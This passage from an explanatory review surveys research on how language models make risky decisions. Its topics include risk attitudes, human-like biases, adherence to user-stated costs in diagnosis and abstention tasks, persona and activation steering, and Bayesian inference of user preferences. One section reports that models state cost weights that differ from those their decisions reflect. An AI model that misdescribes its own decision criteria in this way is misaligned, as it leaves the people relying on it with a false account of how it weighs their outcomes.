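where a larger *β* means more risk aversion. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen3-8B, A is worth 5.6 and B 8.8, so it should prefer B. For Ministral, A is worth 4.4 and B only 0.1, so it should prefer A. An investor who does not specify an attitude to risk could thus get opposite advice from two models. A developer can set the attitude through further training, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama 3.1 8B.

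The models preferred portfolios with both a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely gave circular rankings, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. But when two portfolios were identical, most models favoured a particular position in the list, a bias that could decide a close choice. Adding a third portfolio that was worse on both return and risk also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

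### Preferences and beliefs in four model families

A bad choice can come from inconsistent preferences or from wrong beliefs about the odds. In the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions from research on human biases, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as the pair of problems about receiving $1,000 or $2,000, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The table shows how many questions the largest recent model in each family answered mostly with human-like errors and how many it answered mostly rationally.

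| Model | Human-like errors on preferences (out of 6) | Rational answers on beliefs (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models did better on questions about beliefs but worse on questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

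Two more realistic tasks gave similar results. In one, a model saw a chart of 40 values and had to forecast the next values. Each value equalled a fraction *ρ* of the previous value plus random noise. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10, but someone who treats *ρ* as 0.6 will forecast 30. Smaller models made this kind of error, as people do. Larger models were nearly correct one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. Their forecasts also got worse when the prompt included the formula. In the other task, models looked at stock charts and decided how much to invest. Larger models' investments depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, which also influence people.

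In the pair of preference problems about $1,000 and $2,000, Bini and colleagues count a model as rational only if it chooses the sure option both times. A model that gambled both times would also be consistent, but they would classify it as "other". This doesn't undermine the count of human-like responses, because switching between the sure option and the gamble across the two problems violates expected utility whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

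The trend on preferences has probably not continued. The newest models in the NBER study date from 2024, before reasoning models became common, and the later studies found that newer models came closer to maximising the average payoff. But those studies used different questions, and nobody has repeated the NBER questions on current models.

The simplest instruction that Bini and colleagues tried worked best. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on those about beliefs. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points. Adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help on three questions related to prospect theory. On the same questions, giving the model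 a summary of prospect theory and warning it to avoid the mistakes the theory describes lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

### Are LLMs near-optimal decision-makers?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged LLMs much more favourably in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people (120 per test) with an average age of 19.

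The Iowa Gambling Task supports the claim best. The player draws 80 cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks give high rewards but occasional penalties that more than cancel them out, and the other two give smaller rewards but pay more in the long run. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and all but GPT-4o came close to two standard statistical strategies.

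The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task measures adaptation more than attitudes to risk. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match was correct, and has to notice when the rule changes. Four models beat the human participants and came close to the best possible strategy, while DeepSeek-R1 only equalled the humans. The four models made more errors by sticking to an old rule than in other ways, a mild form of the fixation seen in the medical tests.

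The Cambridge Gambling Task has known odds, but its results support the claim least. A coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player guesses the colour of that box and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score. All the models almost always picked the more common colour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored people, GPT-4o equalled them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse because it bet so little.

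The paper treats always betting 95% as the best strategy because it gives the highest average score, but this is dangerous for anyone who cares about more than the average. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and plays ten rounds with six red boxes and four blue ones, betting on red each time. Betting 95% gives an average final score of 569, but a player who wins six rounds and loses four, the most likely result, ends with 0.03 points. Betting 25% gives an average of 163, but the same six wins and four losses leave the player with 121 points.

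People bet about 25% when the odds were close and raised their bets as the odds improved. The two top-scoring models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% regardless of the odds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that healthy people do not usually play that way. A financial adviser who bet this way would ruin most clients, even though their average wealth would be high.

### Do models copy their errors from people?

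LLMs learn from human writing, so they may simply reproduce the choices it describes. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy such choices, using 100 separate conversations per model and condition.

The experiment used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models were told that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure amount in a single currency. When the sure amount was also 10, so that following the human preference lost no value, that preference swayed 37.5% of the simulated participants. It still swayed 17% when the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery.

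Following other people's preferences could be reasonable if they know something about the currency. The study therefore changed the examples so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like, because 12 units are worth more than 11. The models still copied it about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o wrongly inferred a preference for the currency in every conversation. This result is the study's best evidence that the models copy choices without understanding them.

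Other experiments measured loss aversion, or how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. Someone with a loss aversion of 2 would accept a coin toss only if the possible win were at least twice the possible loss. Before deciding which coin tosses to accept, the models read about an invented experiment whose participants either avoided losses or sought gains. Qwen's loss aversion was 1.74 after it read about people who avoided losses and about 0.94 after it read about people who sought gains. GPT-4o's was about 1.24 and 1.07, respectively. The number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, although the larger experiment deserved more weight.

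Finally, the models read abstracts of real scientific papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human average of 1.96, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. With the full papers, it was 1.52 and 1.08, respectively. Qwen responded much less to the abstracts, and its loss aversion ranged from 1.05 to 1.17.

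Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for LLMs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the text. A model that accepted or rejected bets as the people in the paper did may have been following this instruction. The invented experiment did not have this problem, but it did not label the behaviour as a bias.

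All these texts were in the prompt, so the experiments do not show how the models acquired their default biases. GPT-4o's training data probably included a great deal about human loss aversion, yet without an abstract in the prompt, the model weighed losses only 9% more than gains. This is some evidence against simple copying from the training data.

### The effect of later training

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this later training. It measured the certainty effect and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A model with belief bias might accept the invalid argument "all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent"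 because its conclusion is true. Higher scores mean more bias.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-002), trained on instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003), also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Instruction training may have made the models competent enough to show biases they already had, rather than creating those biases. A model that ignores the content of the options cannot show a certainty effect, and in another test GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was.

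To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two openly published models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. They report in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that, across 32 biases, models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared their instruction data. Fully trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result.

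This is good evidence that the choice of instruction data matters less than what a model has already learned. It is weaker evidence about copying from text in particular, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Every model in the comparison had some instruction training, so the experiment cannot show whether the biases would have appeared without it.

Later training can also change the direction of a bias. OLMo's score for the certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after its original instruction training, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. A negative score means the opposite of the human tendency. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like. The increase between the two GPT-3.5 models fits this idea, but OpenAI has not published all the differences between them.

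The most plausible account is that models acquire these tendencies from pretraining on human text and that later training determines how strongly they appear. The comparisons by Ge and colleagues suggest that mathematical training can almost eliminate them in choices between simple lotteries. Later training probably also explains much of the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since both are trained on large amounts of human writing but only one becomes more cautious when it chooses for a person.

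## Following a user's stated costs and goals

A model's own attitude to risk should not affect its decision once the user has said how bad each outcome would be. In the treatment example, if the patient considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is about 17%. The model only has to estimate the probability and compare it with the threshold, so a tester who knows both numbers can check whether it did.

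### A third option

Doctors can often refer a patient to a specialist instead of deciding themselves. Suppose a false alarm has a cost of 1, a miss has a cost of 5, and a referral has a cost of 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill. If the probability of illness is *p*, the average cost is 1 − *p* for diagnosing the illness, 5*p* for ruling it out, and 0.5 for referring. Ruling it out has a lower average cost than referring when 5*p* is less than 0.5, which means *p* is below 10%. Diagnosing it has a lower average cost than referring when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, which means *p* is above 50%. Between 10% and 50%, referring has the lowest average cost.

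| Probability of illness | Diagnose | Rule out | Refer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Rule out |
| 18.2% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 40% | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Diagnose |

In the original example, the patient's probability of illness was 40% before the blood test and 18% after it. Treatment was the right choice at both probabilities when there were only two options, but referral is right at both once it is available at this price.

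For a referral cost *R*, the best choice is to rule out the illness when its probability is below *R*/*M*, diagnose it above 1 − *R*/*F*, and refer in between. Referral is worth considering only if *R* is less than *F* × *M* / (*F* + *M*), which is 0.83 here. Otherwise, the two-option threshold of 17% applies. A flat referral cost is a simplification, because a delay usually harms an ill patient more than a well one. If referral cost 0.4 for a well patient and 1 for an ill one, the thresholds would be 9% and 37.5%. In both cases, the user's stated costs determine the right choice at every probability.

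### Working out which costs a model acts on

Yamin and colleagues used these three options in their study of revealed preferences. They asked four diagnostic questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, whether someone has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings. Each model stated a probability and made its decision in separate conversations, and the researchers estimated the costs that best explained its decisions. The decision prompt asked whether the model could decide, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it could not decide, the researchers counted this as a referral.

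In full, the formula for the chance of choosing option *a*, whose expected cost is *L*(*a*), is a softmax:

P(*a*) = exp(−*L*(*a*)/*β*) / [sum of exp(−*L*(*b*)/*β*) over all options *b*].

The parameter *β* describes how random the choices are. For the patient with an 18% probability of illness and the costs above, a *β* of 1 gives a 42% chance of referral, 30% of diagnosis and 28% of ruling out. A *β* of 0.1 raises the chance of referral to 94%.

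The formula divides every cost by *β*. Doubling *β* and every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the two cases can't be distinguished from any set of decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore set *β* to 1 and report only ratios, such as the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The absolute size of the fitted costs reflects how regular the choices are and doesn't measure how heavily the model weighs the errors.

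The method also assumes that costs are the same for every patient in a task. A model that treated a missed heart condition as worse in a young patient than in a very old one would look inconsistent, even if there were good reasons for the difference.

### Reported costs and actual decisions

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model for the costs directly, once for the task in general and once for specific patients. They then calculated how often the model's decision was best given its stated probability and a particular set of costs.

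| Model | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for the patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

All the models tended to report a higher cost for a miss, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. A hospital that asked a model how it weighs the two errors would get a misleading answer.

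The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Also, the question asked what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting diagnosis, so a model could answer sincerely without describing its own behaviour. The results are therefore better evidence that the models do not act on the costs they recommend than that they cannot describe the costs they use.

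A model that referred every patient would match its fitted costs perfectly, because the fitted cost of referral would be zero. Several models came close to referring every patient on some tasks. On the diabetes task, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its reported costs in none.

### Telling a model which costs to use

The researchers next added a set of costs to the decision prompt and fitted the model's costs again. They measured how far the cost ratio had moved towards the requested one:

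movement = 1 − log(new ratio / requested ratio) / log(original ratio / requested ratio).

A score of 0 means that the model's ratio did not change, 1 means that it reached the requested ratio, and a negative score means that it moved the wrong way. Suppose a user wants a miss to count five times as much as a false alarm, but the model initially acts as if a miss counted 1.25 times as much. If the instruction raises the model's ratio to 2.5, the model has moved halfway on a log scale and scores 0.5. If the ratio rises to 10, the score is 1.5. When referral is not an option, a ratio of 2.5 means that the model treats patients only if their chance of illness is above 29%, rather than the 17% implied by the user's ratio. A patient with a 20% chance of illness would therefore go untreated.

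Models usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target (a score between 0.8 and 1.2) more often than the other models, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to move too little, and it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to move too far, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Models moved the wrong way more often for the cost of a miss than for the cost of a referral.

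Stating the costs also changed the models' probabilities, which should not depend on how bad an error would be. When the researchers repeated the probability question unchanged, the answers typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. When they added costs to the question, the answers typically differed from the originals by 11 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for Llama 4 Scout. The main analysis avoids this problem by using probabilities the models gave without seeing costs.

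### Predicting what the instruction will achieve

If fitted costs describe a model well, they should predict how much a user gains by stating their own costs. To test this, Yamin and colleagues simulated an ideal decision-maker that used the model's stated probabilities, first with the model's original fitted costs and then with the user's costs. They scored both sets of decisions by the user's costs. For example, if the simulated total falls from 100 to 60, the predicted gain is 40%. If the total for the model's real decisions falls from 100 to 80 after the instruction, the realised gain is only 20%.

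Predicted and realised gains correlated at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the user's costs in the simulation with costs fitted to the decisions the model made after the instruction. They conclude that predictions mostly went wrong because the models adopted the user's costs imperfectly.

The figure of 0.91 overstates how well the method predicts, since the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions whose results they were predicting. The figure of 0.56 is more useful in practice because it relies only on decisions made before the instruction. A developer could therefore use the method to find out roughly where stating the costs would help most.

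### Supplying the probability

In another version, the decision prompt contained the correct probability but no costs. This should improve the model's belief without changing the costs it acts on. Gains predicted on that assumption correlated weakly and negatively with the actual gains (−0.26). The models also acted as if referral had become more costly relative to errors, and when the researchers accounted for this change, the correlation rose to 0.75.

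The sample answers in the prompts may explain part of the change. The sample answer in the original decision prompt showed a model that could not decide, while the one in the prompts that supplied a probability or costs showed a model that could. Models often imitate examples, so this difference alone could have reduced referrals. It also makes the results on requested referral costs harder to interpret.

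Supplying a probability made the decisions much more consistent. When the prompt included the model's own estimate from the earlier conversation, which added no new information, decisions matched the newly fitted costs in 85% to 100% of cases, and GPT-5 with high reasoning matched them every time. Some of the apparent inconsistency in the original decisions may therefore arise because a model asked only for a decision does not work out a probability, or works out a different one.

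The tasks are much simpler than real consultations. Each description is a short list of findings, the condition is either present or absent, and no patient or doctor chose the costs. The study shows how to measure whether a model follows stated costs, but newer models have replaced all of those tested, and the percentages may not apply to them.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Tests outside medicine usually state the costs as a scoring rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *λ* points. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least

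*λ* / (1 + *λ*).

The treatment threshold applies here too, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a forgone point as the miss. The confidence needed to justify answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, but the models answered almost every question regardless, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are scaled by penalty size, and a model that always declined would score 0.

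| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if software applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 67% was far below the required 91%, so by its own estimate it should have declined most questions. In the last column, software compared the stated confidence with the threshold and decided whether to submit the answer. This helped every model, but none did better than a model that always declined, because their confidence was much too high. These models were overconfident and, separately, failed to act on the confidence they stated.

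Other tests found that leading models do respond somewhat to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a test by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always declined. In another test that Moon cites, GPT-4o instead declined too often, turning down 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

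Moon's own experiment shows why counting how often a model declines is not enough to tell whether it follows the user's threshold. The experiment tested 12 versions of small, openly published models, which declined 20% of questions on average at a threshold of 75%. They declined 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and ignoring the threshold.

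Moon also gave the models a candidate answer, its probability of being correct, and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Poor estimates of their own accuracy cannot explain this failure, because the prompt supplied the probability. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

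Developers can also build a penalty into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models effectively ignore penalties stated in a prompt. It proposes training a model with the same three rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*λ* for an error. Models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a single model trained to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt. Training for a fixed penalty suits a company whose costs never change, but is less useful for a general assistant whose users have different costs.

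### Paying for an expert's help

The closest parallel to medical referral comes from You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. A model could answer a multiple-choice question itself or pay to use an expert's answer. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the cost, so the model should consult the expert only if

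its own confidence < expert's accuracy − cost.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 points from answering alone. If consulting an expert who is right 95% of the time deducts 0.2 points, the model should consult, because it would then average 0.75 points. If consulting deducts 0.45 points, the average falls to 0.5, and the model should answer alone.

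You et al. included a waiting cost of 1.5 points for consulting an expert. This makes consultation a mistake at any level of confidence, because even a correct expert answer scores −0.5, while a wrong answer of the model's own scores 0. The seven open models in the main test still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often they did so. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

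These models had to answer with a single digit and with reasoning switched off, so they could not write out the calculation. A wider test covered 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, with response formats that varied by model. At the highest waiting cost, 16 models mistakenly consulted the expert clearly more than half the time, while the rate for 18 others was not clearly above 5%.

Further tests on the seven models suggest that the difficulty is in combining the numbers. The models almost always identified the larger of two numbers. Given the two accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose it 83% to 99.7% of the time. But in a separate test of three of the models on real questions, adding such scores to the prompt usually made the models' own answers less accurate,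 by up to 36 percentage points.

Making the comparison outside the model worked better. With the model's and the expert's answers held fixed, a simple program that chose between them earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the model's own choices. The program did about as well when it used one average accuracy figure per model instead of the model's confidence in each answer. Training three of the models to make the choice themselves also reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. However, it made them less consistent between situations where consulting the expert was worth the same, such as when a free expert is 60% accurate and when one who costs 0.35 points is 95% accurate.

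### Training a model to have a given attitude to risk

A user may state a general attitude to risk instead of separate costs. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, represented such attitudes as utility functions and tried to make small open models follow them. One common family of functions is

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *θ*), or ln(*x*) if *θ* is 1,

where *x* is an amount of money and a higher *θ* means more risk aversion. Take an even chance of $50 or $200, which is worth $125 on average. Its certainty equivalent is $100 if *θ* is 1, $107 if *θ* is 0.71, and $178 if *θ* is −5, which describes someone who seeks risk. Offered a certain $105, the first person would take it and the other two would gamble.

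The researchers generated pairs of lotteries and used a target utility function, with some randomness, to choose between them. Showing a model up to 40 of these choices in the prompt did not make it follow the function better. They then trained models on such choices, either to reproduce the preferred option (supervised fine-tuning) or to favour it over the rejected one (direct preference optimisation). With the second method, six models matched the target's choices on new lotteries 85% to 98% of the time. Because of the randomness, the target function would have scored 94% to 99.9%.

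The trained risk attitude carried over to choices among four lotteries, though less accurately. It carried over poorly to non-financial risks. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, models trained on different values of *θ* differed most on financial questions and much less on those about health, recreation, ethics and social life. Training a model to be careful with money may therefore not make it careful with medical advice.

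Wang and colleagues also checked whether any standard utility function described the models' choices before this training. The best one predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, but only 60% of those made by a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Guessing would have predicted about 50%. Fitted preferences mean little for a model like that, so anyone who uses the method should report how well the fitted function predicts the choices.

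### Personas that are cautious or bold

A simpler approach is to tell a model what kind of person to be, which can change its answers greatly. On a financial risk questionnaire, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 when Wang and colleagues told it to be aggressive, and 15.9 when they told it to be cautious. But telling a model to be cautious does not specify how cautious it should be, and the model may apply the instruction where caution is irrelevant.

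Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested personas in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. If it is worth $30 and the highest rival bid is $25, any bid above $25 wins the item for $25, a profit of $5, while a bid of $24 loses the auction. If the highest rival bid is $35, a bid of $36 wins the item at a loss of $5. The best strategy is the same for cautious and bold bidders, so a persona's attitude to risk should not affect its bid.

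The researchers defined each persona by how much that person would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The risk-averse persona would pay $4, the risk-neutral one $5, and the risk-seeking one $6.

| Persona | Average distance between bid and true value |
|---|---|
| None | $3.20 |
| Risk averse | $4.71 |
| Risk neutral | $2.57 |
| Risk seeking | $3.49 |

Only the increase for the risk-averse persona was statistically significant, and it was not significant in a stricter test that treated each of the four models as a single observation. With the risk-seeking persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed much more than the average across models, overbidding by a mean of $8.40. In a similar task where students ranked schools and an honest ranking was always best, the risk-averse persona raised the error rate from about 4% to 19%.

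GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B adopted the persona's language more readily than its attitude. Under the risk-averse persona, 99% of their written plans used words about risk, up from 29%. The persona did not help, but a short explanation that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, reduced the average error to $1.95. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models can already bid close to the true value.

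### Steering an internal feature

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, did this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each associated with a concept. They chose a feature linked to avoidance and caution and added its direction *d* to the model's internal state *r*:

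new state = *r* + *α* × *d*.

As the strength *α* increased, the model's probability of choosing US Treasury bonds over a fund that tracks the stock market rose smoothly. Instructions to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk averse also raised this probability, but in sudden jumps. GPT-5.5 showed similar jumps when instructed this way.

A jump can be correct. Someone who becomes steadily more risk averse will prefer the fund up to some point and the bonds beyond it, so a decisive chooser should switch suddenly. The smooth response is useful mainly because it lets a developer make small adjustments.

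The evidence for steering is better in a choice between two projects with equal risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, and the steered model chose the $12 million project at every steering strength tested. When the researchers instead told the model to be increasingly risk averse, it eventually chose the $7 million project. This is the same kind of mistake as in the auction, where a request for caution affected a decision that involved no trade-off between risk and reward.

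Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to side effects of the instruction. In the choice between the fund and the bonds, the instruction also changed features linked to other financial concepts, and the largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion. In the choice between projects, it weakened features linked to evaluating investments. Steering appears to have fewer side effects by this measure, partly because it is designed to change only one feature at the point where the researchers intervene. The correct choices under steering are stronger evidence for the method, but they come from one small model and a few simple questions.

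Steering also requires access to a model's internal state, which users of commercial services do not have. The strength *α* does not correspond to a fixed ratio of costs, so to serve a patient who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, a developer would have to try different strengths on cases with known probabilities until the model's decision changed at a probability of 17%, and then check that the setting also worked for other illnesses.

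## Inferring goals the user has not stated

Few users tell a model how bad each outcome would be for them. Someone who asks for a flight to London rarely says how much an hour of travel time is worth to them. A model choosing a flight for them can infer their priorities from their earlier choices or ask them.

### Learning preferences from choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested how well LLMs infer a user's priorities. In each of five rounds, a simulated user and a model see three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one and then learns which one the user chose. The user never describes any preferences.

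Each user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for every feature. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means that price does not matter. Each feature runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A flight's value to the user is the weighted sum of its features, and the user picks the flight with the highest value. There are 624 possible users, not counting one who is indifferent to everything.

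Suppose the flights differ only in price and duration, and the user is equally likely to be one of two travellers. The thrifty traveller has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, while the hurried traveller has weights of −0.5 on price and −1 on duration.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Value to thrifty traveller | Value to hurried traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 (0.1) | 12 h 12 min (0.6) | −0.40 | −0.65 |
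| 2 | $460 (0.4) | 8 h 18 min (0.4) | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | $820 (0.8) | 2 h 27 min (0.1) | −0.85 | −0.50 |

If the user picks flight 3, the probability that they are the hurried traveller rises from 50% to 100%. Real people are less consistent. If hurried travellers picked flight 3 in 80% of cases and thrifty ones in 10%, the choice would have a likelihood ratio of 8, and the probability would rise to 89%. If one flight were both the cheapest and the fastest, both travellers would pick it, and the probability would stay at 50%.

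Qiu and colleagues compared the LLMs with a program called the Bayesian assistant. It starts with all 624 users equally likely and eliminates those who would have chosen differently. It then averages the remaining users' weights and uses those averages to recommend the best flight. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

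| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models hardly improved after the first round, but Llama 3 70B improved more than the human participants did.

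Gemma 2 9B's recommendations did not improve when it reasoned step by step or when it had 30 rounds instead of five. Even when the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it was right only 38% of the time. It therefore had difficulty not only inferring preferences but also using them to make a choice, a failure it shared with the models that ignored stated costs.

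Qiu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which may do better. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models had to work out which button was biased. All eight set-ups with extended reasoning became more accurate as they received more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Among the set-ups without added reasoning, only GPT-4.1 mini clearly improved with more evidence.

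### Bayesian teaching

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching. They used 6,240 five-round conversations in which the Bayesian assistant made the recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, on flights and on two tasks that were not in the training data.

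| Model | Trained on | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Nothing further | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing further | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing further | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
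| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though about 40% of the guesses were wrong, mostly in early rounds. This is probably because a correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so the evidence in the conversation cannot explain it. The Bayesian assistant's guesses always follow from the evidence, even when they are wrong, so every example shows how to get from the user's past choices to a recommendation.

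Two further experiments with Gemma support this explanation. Errors alone do not help, since accuracy after training was only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. The advantage also does not depend on the teacher starting with the right prior. When the teacher's prior was the opposite of Gemma's own expectations, the trained model was still right 66% of the time, compared with 61% after training on correct answers.

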